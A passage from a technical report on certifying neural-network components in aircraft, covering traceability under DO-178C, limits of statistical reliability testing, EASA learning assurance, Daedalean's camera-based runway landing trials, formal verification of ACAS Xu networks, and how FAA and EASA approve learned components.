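Tracing fails for a related reason. In the ordinary program, the number 30 comes from the requirement about the starting level, and the rate of one level per tonne comes from the requirement about fuel. The network stores neither number separately. Its output rises by 1 per tonne because its two output weights are 3 and 2, and 3 − 2 = 1. Output weights of 4 and 3, with a final constant of 11, would give the same output up to five tonnes. The weight 3 can't be traced to a particular requirement, because it has its effect only in combination with the other weights, and many combinations give the same behaviour. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to trained models, because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices.

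The weights come from the training data. Suppose that the training examples are from short flights, on which no aircraft burned more than five tonnes of fuel. The faulty network matches all of them exactly, but so does a network with output weights of 1 and 0 and a constant of 29, which is correct up to eight tonnes. The examples give developers no reason to prefer either network, and both would also pass a final test on flights held back from the same set.

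The examples thus serve the same purpose as detailed requirements in a conventional project, and Luettig and colleagues treat the data as the low-level requirements. A gap in the data is then a gap in the specification. But the developers can recognise the gap only if they have also written down, independently of the data, that the function must work up to eight tonnes. If the data were the whole specification, the faulty network would be correct by definition. An independent statement is easy to write for cruising levels. It is much harder to write for a camera system that has to recognise runways, because nobody can list every kind of light, surface and weather in advance, and this difficulty is often why developers use machine learning.

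### Why DAL D is easier

At DAL D, the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements and none for structural coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues use this to argue that a company can already certify a network of low criticality under the existing standard. They propose that the company train the network while designing the system, before the software project begins, and hand the finished network to the programmers as a set of low-level requirements. The programmers code its arithmetic as they would code any other formula, and the testers check the result against ordinary high-level requirements. (Treating the weights as a separate data file would not work, because DO-178C would then require the company to verify all the behaviour that results from the file.)

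The argument seems sound, and it fits Collins's cruise-level network, which has DAL D. But it works because DAL D leaves out the checks that fail on learned components. According to Cofer, testers at DAL D treat the software as a black box and nothing in the process addresses unintended functions, so a regulator might also want to see the training data and the intended conditions of use. At DAL C and above, the company has to verify the low-level requirements themselves, and a reviewer cannot tell whether a network is accurate and consistent by reading it. Researchers have nevertheless made the case at DAL C for a few functions, such as recognising runway signs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and concludes that higher levels need methods designed for AI.

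### Testing until the failures stop

If the inside of a network is so hard to check, a company might propose simply to test the finished component until it has proved reliable. Elementary statistics give the price. Suppose that a component fails with probability p in each trial. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The testers want n to be so large that a component this bad would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

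(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation n ≈ 3/p holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If the component completes n trials without a failure, the testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below p. A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 4.7/p.

| Failure probability to support | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Time for one aircraft in continuous flight, at one trial per hour |
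|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About four months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 342,000 years |

The last two rows correspond to the hourly limits for major and catastrophic failure conditions on a large aeroplane.

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot confirm such low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, a limit ten times stricter than the last row of the table. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough. For one experimental program,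 Butler and Finelli extrapolated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) treats probability as an observer's degree of belief. An observer with no prior knowledge who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer must first watch it run that long without failing or already have very strong grounds for confidence. A good development method does not supply such grounds by itself. If all ten earlier products of a method proved reliable enough, an observer who knew nothing else should put the chance that the next one will be too at 11 in 12.

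A computer can now run a small network a million times a second, so three billion trials take less than an hour. Butler and Finelli accepted that speed can help in some cases. They calculated that a system that receives only one input a day in service, but can be tested on one in a tenth of a second, would take about 1.3 years to test to their target. But speed helps only if there are enough realistic inputs and somebody knows the right answer to each. The cruise-level network is an unusually favourable case because the conventional algorithm it replaces can supply the answers. A runway detector has no such reference, and simulated images are only as good as the simulator.

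The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of conditions as real use, that the component stays the same throughout and that testers recognise every failure. Data for learned components easily break these assumptions. A camera may record 1,000 images during one approach, but they show the same runway in the same light, so they count for little more than one trial. The toy network passes any number of trials if they are all below five tonnes. If developers retrain the component after a failure, the count starts again, because retraining can change every weight. A repair to ordinary code can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini would count only failure-free running after the last repair.

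Aviation regulators do accept statistical evidence in some cases. Luettig and colleagues cite the European rules for landing in low visibility, where one method requires at least 46 successful approaches for 90% confidence. By the formula above, with 0.10 in place of 0.05, those successes show at that confidence that the failure rate is at most about 5%. The same rules allow a touchdown too close to the start of the runway only about once in a million landings, so manufacturers have to support that figure by other means, such as simulation. An alternative to the 46-approach method uses only 30 approaches but measures how far each one deviates and extrapolates from those measurements.

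Extrapolating from a few tests suits physical things, whose behaviour usually changes smoothly. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, NASA researcher Neogi (2024) argues that a few tests of a learned component don't justify conclusions about how it will behave in all conditions. Neogi still regards testing as indispensable, but finds it unclear what "coverage" means for these components.

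### Randomness and measured failure rates

Describing neural networks in terms of probability encourages the idea that their answers are random. EUROCAE's web page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) likewise argues that a trained network violates DO-178C's assumption that the same input always produces the same output.

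A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, as Ford said of the cruise-level network. Randomness usually enters during training, when developers start from random weights and present the examples in random order, so a second run may produce a different network. However, some models in use pick among possible outputs at random by design, and parallel processors can round a long sum differently from one run to the next. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also quotes a better formulation of the problem, from an earlier study of neural networks in aviation, which says that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical. Developers can measure how often a network meets its requirement, but they cannot derive each answer from the requirement.

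Regulators do not rely on a measured failure rate to approve conventional software, although people suppose they do. A DAL is not a failure rate, and at the higher levels nobody measures one, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from how a program was developed, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed".

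A learned component therefore differs from ordinary code in lacking the readable requirements and code that let reviewers judge whether a design is right, not in failing a measurement that ordinary code has passed. By Littlewood and Strigini's argument, even that evidence is too weak to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, though decades of service have since added to it. A wrong answer from conventional code is also usually a defect to fix, whereas the requirement for a learned component may permit errors from the start. As Luettig and colleagues point out, the safety assessment then has to show that these errors do no harm, even on data the developers have never seen.

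### The Statement of Concerns and later proposals

In 2021 the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a jointly written review known as the Statement of Concerns. SAE issued it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988), and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022). It covers the standards for whole systems and for hardware as well as DO-178C. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports the statement's conclusion that these standards are inadequate for AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

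Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise concerns that go beyond traceability and coverage. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that ordinary verification is poorly suited to find. Designers and users may be unable to interpret what a component does. A component with probabilistic performance introduces uncertainty into the conventional systems connected to it. The FAA and EASA have both endorsed this assessment.

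The difficulty with connected systems also affects one of aviation's standard protections, combining components that fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from two networks trained on the same examples, and Luettig and colleagues doubt whether the usual credit for redundancy can apply to learned components.

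The working group is drafting a remedy called learning assurance, which consists of planned evidence about the data and the training. The standard, ED-324, was still a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's worry that the standard emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished component. Neogi partly supports this worry, saying that better processes probably produce better components but that this correlation cannot be the only evidence.

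In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose measuring how often the finished component fails. A regulator would set a tolerable failure probability and a range of inputs, and developers would show by sampling that the network stays within the limit. The developers would take an input, disturb it slightly at random many times, and record each time the highest confidence the network assigns to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, the developers can calculate how often a score would cross the danger threshold, even if none did in the sample. On ACAS Xu networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates came within 1% of the true probabilities in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

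The method needs far fewer trials than 3/p because it assumes a shape for the distribution. For very rare failures, the answer depends mostly on that assumption, in a region where the sample contains no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always fit the assumed shape. They also measure a network's response to small disturbances of chosen inputs, not its failure rate in service. They cite aviation's one in a billion as a threshold that regulators can verify, but this is only half right, because nobody verifies it for the software by measurement.

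For small networks, developers can sometimes replace sampling with a check of the whole range. The toy network's output never changes by more than 3,000 feet per tonne, so if testers try every tenth of a tonne from zero to eight (81 tests), the output for any other input in that range is within 150 feet of a tested one. Christensen and colleagues do something similar for simplified versions of ACAS X. They run the network on every point of a fine grid of inputs and store the original table's answer wherever the two differ. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons matched at least 97% of the table. The combined system matches the table at every grid point and, for the horizontal version, takes up almost a thousand times less memory than the full table.

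Checking a network at every point on a grid of inputs gives stronger evidence than testing any sample, but few functions allow it. The check covers only the grid points, whereas an earlier version of the method covered whole regions of inputs. Each added input also multiplies the number of points, so seven inputs with 81 values each would need about 23 trillion checks. Most importantly, the method requires a complete table of correct answers. The designers of ACAS X had such a table before anyone trained a network, but none exists for a camera looking for a runway.

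## Learning assurance: the evidence asked of developers

Developers cannot check a runway camera's network case by case, so regulators ask for evidence about its development and performance. EASA calls this learning assurance. According to the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it consists of the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on inputs that were not in its training data, and stay stable when inputs vary. Developers apply learning assurance to the ML constituent, which is one or more trained models and the processing of their inputs and outputs.

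The Swiss company Daedalean helped develop the method and then tried it on a real system. Two joint studies with EASA, published in 2020 and 2021, described the steps. A third project, with the FAA, ran from September 2020 to September 2021 and included flight tests. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the project in detail in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. Their report does not represent FAA policy. Although they worked for Daedalean, they are frank about what the company left undone.

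### The landing system

The system guides a small aircraft towards a runway much as a radio-based instrument landing system would, but with a camera as its only external sensor. The camera takes six images a second. One neural network finds the runway in the image, and ordinary software tracks it from one image to the next. A second network takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the runway and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as how its two sides converge and the point where they would meet. Ordinary software converts these into the aircraft's position and orientation, which also take six numbers, and smooths successive estimates. It needs the runway's width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away.

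Daedalean considered two uses of the guidance. In the first, a pilot sees it on a display and can compare it with the view outside. Undetected wrong guidance is then a major failure condition, so the company assigned the function DAL C. In the second, the guidance steers an aircraft with no pilot in the loop. The same error could make the aircraft hit the ground, so the function is assigned DAL A.

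### Requirements and the operational design domain

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from general requirements to details, then up the right side, verifying each level. The W-shaped process adds a second V for the learned component. The first V ends when engineers verify the trained model on the computers that trained it, and the second covers moving the model to aircraft hardware and verifying it there.

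| Step | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Statements of function, accuracy and operating conditions, linked to the system's requirements |
| Data management | Data sets with records of origin, labelling and inspection, and an analysis of what they cover |
| Training | Targets fixed in advance and a record of every training run |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on untouched test data, limits on the expected error in service, and studies of the worst errors and of stability |
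| Implementation | A record of each change made to fit the model to aircraft hardware |
| Verification as installed | The same tests repeated on that hardware, with running time and memory use |
| Independent check | Confirmation that test data stayed out of training and that the data match the requirements |

The requirements include the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the landing system, these are paved, marked runways in daylight, with visibility of at least four kilometres and the sun more than 5° above the horizon. The aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.5° to 8°, and no more than 5° to either side. Daedalean also set numerical ranges for the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the images.

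Requirements like these specify what the data team should collect, and a tester can check each one. But they do not capture everything that could matter in an image, such as the terrain and buildings around an airfield. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that developers also gather many unlabelled images and use statistical methods to describe their variety, though they concede that such descriptions are harder to interpret.

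### Complete and representative data

Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and more than 30,000 synthetic ones. People marked the runway in every real image, which took a trained annotator about 20 seconds per image, or more than 1,100 hours in all. The development team inspected samples of each batch and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it, so that the people who used the data did not also produce it. Every file had a digital fingerprint, which let the company trace any trained model back to the flights that supplied its images.

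The data have to be complete, leaving no part of the ODD empty, and representative, with conditions in about the same proportions as in service. An average error holds only for the mix of conditions that produced it. Suppose a network's error averages 1° in clear air and 5° in haze. If 95% of the test images show clear air, the overall average is 1.2°, but an operator who flies in haze half the time will see an average of 3°.

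To measure completeness, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten equal intervals, which gives 1,000 boxes. About 700 contained at least one image. The empty boxes were mostly combinations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The dataset also lacked images of bad weather, deserts and runways more than 50 metres wide. The danger is a good reason not to collect those images, but the dangerous combinations lie inside the stated ODD. A company seeking approval would have to either fill the boxes with synthetic images and justify relying on them, or narrow the ODD.

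The 70% figure also depends on how many parameters the analysts count. If they add the aircraft's three orientation angles and divide each parameter into ten intervals, they get a million boxes. All of Daedalean's images could fill at most 23% of those, even without counting weather, season or terrain. No project can fill every box at that level of detail, so developers have to argue that performance changes smoothly enough between the boxes they did fill.

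### Training and the first results

Developers should choose their measures of success before training starts, so that they cannot later pick the ones that make the result look best. They divide the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to compare candidate models repeatedly on images outside the training set. These repeated comparisons gradually fit the choice of model to the validation set too, so developers must leave the test set untouched until the end.

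Training proceeds by trial and error. In Daedalean's account of training a network to find runways, the first run overfitted, meaning that errors fell on the training images but rose on the validation images. A simpler model with more varied images did poorly on both. The company then changed the size of the adjustments during training, added more image variations, and reached its target on the fourth run described. A regulator can see from the record of such runs how many attempts preceded the chosen model.

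The second network also learned to estimate its own uncertainty. For a single output with error e and stated standard deviation σ, the quantity that training tries to minimise is, apart from a constant,

L = ln σ + e² / 2σ²

Suppose the error is 10 pixels. L is 50 if the network outputs σ = 1, 2.8 if it outputs σ = 10, and 4.6 if it outputs σ = 100. Because training minimizes L, it favors a σ that matches the size of the error over one that is too small or too large. If the estimates are accurate and the errors follow a normal distribution, about 68% of errors will fall within one predicted standard deviation.

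Daedalean did not prepare a test set for this project, because the system was still in design and a suitable set would have cost too much. It used validation images instead. Some were taken on the same approaches as the training images, a fraction of a second apart, and others showed runways that were not in the training data. After 275 training cycles, the results for two of the six outputs were as follows.

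| Measure | Held-back images of familiar runways | Unfamiliar runways |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the image of the point where the sides meet: median error | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels |
| The same: error exceeded in 5% of images | 16.8 pixels | 292.4 pixels |
| The same: errors within the stated standard deviation | 73% | 23% |
| Left-right angle: median error | 0.4° | 1.7° |
| The same: error exceeded in 5% of images | 1.8° | 6.6° |
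| The same: errors within the stated standard deviation | 78% | 22% |

Balduzzi and colleagues infer that the network had memorised some features of the runways in its training data. On unfamiliar runways its errors were larger, and its uncertainty estimates were far too small for two outputs. On the pooled data, Daedalean's combination of four networks tended to overestimate its uncertainty, so an average over all runways would have hidden the problem.

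### How far measured accuracy carries over

EASA's guidance includes an objective, numbered LM-04, that asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's average error on the data in hand, E_in, and its average error over everything it will meet in service, E_out:

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the chance that the sample was unlucky and the guarantee fails. For errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and n independent test images, the tolerance is

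ε = zσ / √n

where z depends only on δ. Daedalean chose δ so that its whole set of bounds would fail with a probability of at most one in ten million, which makes z about 5.7. It measured errors in multiples of the network's stated standard deviation, assumed cautiously that σ was below 5, and supposed a test set of a million images. The tolerance is then 5.7 × 5 / 1,000, or about 0.03. For one output the measured average was 0.284, so the true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

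This looks tight because it treats the million images as independent, but Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors typically persist for about three seconds, or 18 images. A sceptic might even count each 90-second approach as a single observation.

| What counts as one independent trial | Number of trials | Tolerance if σ = 5 | Tolerance if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 1,000,000 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
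| Every three seconds | About 55,600 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Every approach | About 1,850 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The last column uses a value slightly above the spreads that Daedalean measured. Even its strictest figure may be good enough for a statement about the average, but safety depends on rare large errors. To estimate how often those occur, the company has to assume that errors stay normally distributed far from the average, and its own plots depart from a normal distribution mainly at the extremes. Without that assumption, a million independent images with no large error would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about three in a million images produce one. At six images a second, that still allows one about every 15 hours. The smoothing software can compensate for a single bad estimate but not for several in a row.

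The calculation has two further weaknesses. First, the company did not have the million images. It assumed, for the sake of the example, that a test set of that size would give the same values as its validation results. It estimated that collecting such a set would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labelling it would take 20 people about six weeks. Second, the company left out one runway whose errors were clearly biased, probably because of too little training data. A bound applies only to conditions like those in the sample, so this one does not cover the runway where the network did worst, which is the case a regulator would most want to know about.

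Other bounds are calculated from the complexity of the model and the training data and don't need a large test set, but they are much too loose for networks of practical size. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for a well-known image-recognition task that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5%, when the measured accuracy was 65%. They recommend using large test sets to get numerical bounds and using the theory to judge whether a model is needlessly complex.

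In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expected to complete its list of acceptable methods partly from the results of MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, MLEAP investigated practical ways to demonstrate the bounds that LM-04 requires and assessed whether verification tools were feasible. They still describe companies meeting the objective through a mix of extensive testing on difficult data and theoretical analysis, with no single accepted calculation.

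### Small changes to the input

Developers also have to show that a network is robust, which includes stability under small changes to its input. For an input x, an allowed disturbance r and an allowed change d in the output, the requirement is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ d for every x′ within r of x

The word "every" makes this hard to show for images. A crop of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours contains 49,152 numbers. Suppose a neuron adds them up with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and every number changes by one of the 255 steps between black and white, which nobody would notice. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.009. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by 1.9, more than 200 times as far.

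A tester who adds random noise to images will almost never come across the second case, so these tests support claims about typical disturbances. A worst-case claim needs either a deliberate search for bad directions or a mathematical proof. Which claim a regulator should require depends on the threat. An attacker might choose the worst direction on purpose, but in ordinary flying the more likely problems are rain on the lens, glare and shadows, which change an image a great deal and in a structured way. Stability under tiny changes is little evidence of stability under these conditions, so developers need evidence about both.

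Daedalean did not study the stability of its network under small changes and listed this as work for a full process. It calculated how errors in the six outputs would affect the aircraft's calculated position. Errors had little effect when the aircraft was lined up with the runway and within one kilometre of it, but the calculated distance was sensitive to errors in the left-right angle when the aircraft was at a medium distance and well off to one side. That angle was also one of the outputs with elevated errors on unfamiliar runways, and the authors said it needed further analysis.

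### On the aircraft

Developers train a model on powerful computers that would not qualify as avionics, then move it to other hardware. To make it run faster, they may store its weights with fewer digits or remove connections. Each change can alter the outputs. Storing weights between −4 and 4 in 256 steps can shift each weight by up to 0.016. In the toy cruise-level network, whose two neurons both equal 3 after burning two tonnes of fuel, this could move the recommended altitude by up to 94 feet. EASA therefore expects developers to document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model.

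The company then repeats the evaluation on the aircraft's own hardware. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this also reduces the regulator's need to trust the training computers, since the performance evidence comes from the model that will fly. The draft industry standard, ED-324, takes a similar approach. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that examining software or hardware items separately cannot verify that the implemented model is faithful to the trained one, so the check has to wait until those items are integrated.

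Daedalean's prototype was well short of this stage. It ran on a commercial graphics processor, and its flight software was not meant to satisfy DO-178C. On 31 March 2021 the company flew it in a Cessna 182 in Florida, with FAA staff invited aboard, for two flights and 18 approaches. The first approach was to a runway in the training data. Guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the approach. The system also worked on a runway outside the training data with the sun in the camera's view.

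The failures had several causes:

- During sharp turns the system briefly lost the runway, because the onboard computer could run the detecting network only once every 1.4 seconds.
- On two approaches to an unfamiliar airport, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the right one. It recognised that its uncertainty was too high and gave no guidance.
- A wrong runway width in the database made the system underestimate distance and height.
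- Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.
- On two approaches in the second flight, made in fading light, it locked on to something other than the runway and gave wrong guidance.
- FAA pilots reported that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. Their claim about the failures is fair, since some came from slow hardware or bad data and others occurred outside the ODD. Daedalean had also switched off the check meant to reject unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. But there were too few flights to support a claim about reliability. Even 18 perfect approaches would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 15%.

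### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof about every input in a range. With the toy network for cruising levels, for example, a company might want to prove that the recommendation does not exceed 38,000 feet for any fuel burn x from zero to eight tonnes.

The neuron a is positive throughout this range, so only b can switch between its two formulas, which leaves two cases to check. Up to five tonnes, b is positive and the output is 30 + x, which is at most 35. Above five tonnes, the output is 20 + 3x, which exceeds 38 when x is above 6. The proof therefore fails, and the output of 44,000 feet at eight tonnes is a counterexample. For the alternative network that computes 30 + x up to eight tonnes, the claim is proved for every number in the range, including those nobody tested.

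Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so listing them all is infeasible for the 300 neurons of each ACAS Xu network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a method that examines a split only when the proof requires it, and tried it on these networks. They proved for many of the networks that, when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never indicates that there is no conflict. They also found an input that violated a different rule. A developer can respond to such an input by retraining the network or adding a check for the region around it.

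The ACAS Xu networks were a favourable choice for formal proof. Their five inputs have physical meanings, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write a safety rule as a statement about numbers. The proofs cover only the rules that somebody thought to write, and do not establish that the network gives good advice in situations those rules do not cover.

Recent work addresses other questions about the same family of systems. Levy and Perl (2026) use sampling to estimate how often a network breaks a limit, because knowing whether it ever does is of little use when a few violations are certain. Christensen and colleagues (2026) store exceptions, which makes a proof about the network's internal cases unnecessary at the grid points.

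Researchers have also tried to extract rules from a trained network. NASA (2024) describes a tool called Prophecy, which looks for rules of the form "whenever these inner neurons behave in this way, the output has this property". For the toy network, one such rule would be that whenever b is positive, the recommendation equals 30 + x. An engineer can compare this rule with the requirement and approve it. Because the rule does not apply when b is zero, it also points the engineer to the region where the fault lies.

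Formal proof can establish much less about the landing system. Proving that the network finds every runway would require a mathematical definition of the set of all images that contain one, which nobody can write. Developers can instead try to prove stability around particular images, but the network has 49,152 inputs, while ACAS Xu has five. Even a successful proof would cover only a tiny region around each image and would not show that the network was right about the image itself.

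The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, evaluates current methods for verifying learned components and ways to limit the damage when they fail, such as monitoring during operation and planned fallbacks. It finds that the industry needs better methods for handling uncertainty in these models and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The research ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it does not cover the methods of 2026. Those methods would probably not change its main conclusion, because they work best on small networks with a known correct answer.

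### Process or product

EASA and the committee drafting ED-324 organise their requirements around the steps of development. The FAA worries about this emphasis, and in technical meetings with industry it has described six characteristics of a trained model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects applicants to define requirements based on these characteristics and to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The landing system shows what such evidence might look like.

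| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Evidence from Daedalean's system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Median error of 0.4° in the left-right angle on familiar runways |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD and outside it | Useful guidance on most approaches; a river tracked as a runway |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Median error of 1.7° in the same angle on unfamiliar runways |
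| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | Bounds on the average error, for a test set that did not exist |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Not studied for small changes to the image |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs by the modelling data | About 70% of the position boxes |

The best reason for the FAA's position is that a well-run process can produce a poor model. Daedalean planned its work, controlled its data and recorded its training, but the network still did much worse on runways it had not been trained on. Measurements revealed this, and a regulator who read only the plans and inspection records would not have discovered it.

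Supporters of EASA's approach can reply that measurements mean little unless regulators know how the developers obtained them. The median errors of 0.4° and 1.7° come from the same network. The first is lower because the test images were near-copies of training images, which a regulator could not discover from the finished model. Only records of where each image came from and how the company divided the data can show that a test was independent. Regulators also have to rely on process evidence when the required failure rate is too low for any feasible amount of testing to demonstrate.

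The second argument seems stronger on what a regulator needs to see, because no result can be interpreted without records of the data and how it was divided. But good records should not excuse a bad result, so the first argument seems stronger on what should decide the outcome. The two positions overlap a good deal in practice. EASA's objectives already require measured performance on independent data, and the FAA's sixth characteristic concerns the data as much as the model. The disagreement matters most for steps such as documenting every training run. EASA would want the record in any case, whereas a strict product approach could do without it if the final test were large, independent and representative.

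Some engineers organise the evidence around neither. In their work on the DAL A runway alignment system, Paul, Prince and colleagues use Overarching Properties, a set of three general claims that a developer must support. The claims are that the stated behaviour is what the users need, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. A developer can support each claim with process records, measurements or proofs, and reviewers look for gaps in the argument. This suits learned components because it does not require readable code. The third claim is the hardest to support for a network, because its unwanted behaviour is spread across the same weights as its wanted behaviour, leaving no separate "extra" part to inspect.

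## How learned components are approved now in Europe and the United States

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a rule in force that lists the evidence a company must supply for a learned component. The company has to agree on the evidence with the regulator for each project, under the safety rules that cover all aircraft equipment. EASA publishes detailed guidance on what it expects, while the FAA publishes principles and settles the details project by project. The industry standard that both may eventually accept was still a draft in October.

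The steps are similar on both sides of the Atlantic:

1. The company states the function and the conditions of use, and carries out the ordinary safety assessment, which determines the DAL.
2. It checks that the regulator will consider the project at all. Both agencies want a model that stays fixed in service. EASA also requires that developers trained it on examples with known answers and that its DAL is C or lower.
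3. It tells the regulator early that the function is learned, and describes the network, the data and the tests.
4. The two sides agree in writing on any additional requirements and on the evidence that will satisfy them.
5. The company produces the evidence, and the regulator audits it.
6. The regulator approves the equipment and its installation in particular aircraft.

A company has to repeat part of this work whenever it changes the component. The FAA expects developers to assure each retrained version, so a company that collects useful data on every flight can update its network only as often as it can repeat the assurance work. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also wants companies to analyze the consequences of moving an unchanged model to a different processor, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

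### The FAA: existing rules and issue papers

The United States seems to have no regulation written for learned components, and the FAA does not expect to need one for models that stay fixed in service. In the roadmap it signed in July 2024, the agency points to its general rules for systems and equipment, which require manufacturers to show that their equipment performs its intended function and that they have reduced the effects of any failure to an acceptable level. These rules do not prescribe how the equipment works inside, and the FAA applied them to software when it first appeared in aircraft. But manufacturers show compliance through more detailed standards, and the FAA considers the existing ones for software and complex electronic hardware inadequate for learned components. Each applicant therefore needs another means of compliance.

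The FAA and the applicant work out how to handle a learned component in an issue paper, a document that records an unusual point in a certification project, each side's position, and the resolution. The FAA uses issue papers for all kinds of novel features. For a learned component, the paper usually leaves the rule unchanged and records how the company will show that it has met it. If the rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA can also impose a special condition, an additional requirement for that design. It publishes special conditions but generally not issue papers, which contain details of a company's product.

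The FAA wants these individual agreements to develop into general policy. Its roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft memo for the end of 2024. The statement would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss it early, and the memo would list points for the FAA and the applicant to consider. "Certification position papers", which would set out stable policy for particular uses, were due in early 2026. The roadmap gave no date for the more authoritative advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, a web page last updated on 28 September 2026, listed no drafts. The agency may have finished some of these documents earlier, but a company that starts now should still expect to negotiate its own issue paper.

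The FAA expects common criteria to emerge from three kinds of use: networks that stand in for equations too slow to solve in flight, networks that recognise features in an image, and networks that perceive the aircraft's surroundings. It also plans to keep its own staff directly involved in AI projects, whereas in ordinary projects it delegates many findings to authorised employees of the manufacturer. Direct involvement is sensible while nobody has much experience, but it makes the pace of approvals depend on the number of FAA specialists who understand machine learning. The roadmap mentions a newly hired chief adviser and "several certification specialists with AI experience".

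A good argument for proceeding project by project is that a network recommending cruising levels needs different evidence from one that looks for runways. The FAA doubts that a single guideline could cover every application. In a policy statement, AIA, a trade association of American aerospace manufacturers, similarly asks regulators to add rules only where they find gaps and to begin with low-risk uses.

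The drawback is that a second company cannot easily learn what the first one agreed. The FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. Issue papers also draw complaints outside AI. A bill on air taxis that a Senate committee passed on 22 July 2026 would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the process and to specify when a manufacturer must submit an issue paper, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*. The full Senate had not yet voted on it, and the House version was still in committee.

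### What Collins and the FAA agreed

The best-documented American case is Collins's Recommended Cruise Level network. After Collins submitted its description of the network and its test results, the FAA recorded the agreed method of compliance in an approved issue paper (project number SP06883WI-Q). The agreement applies to several TSOs, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment, so Collins can use it for more than one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA did not relax its demands on the network even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

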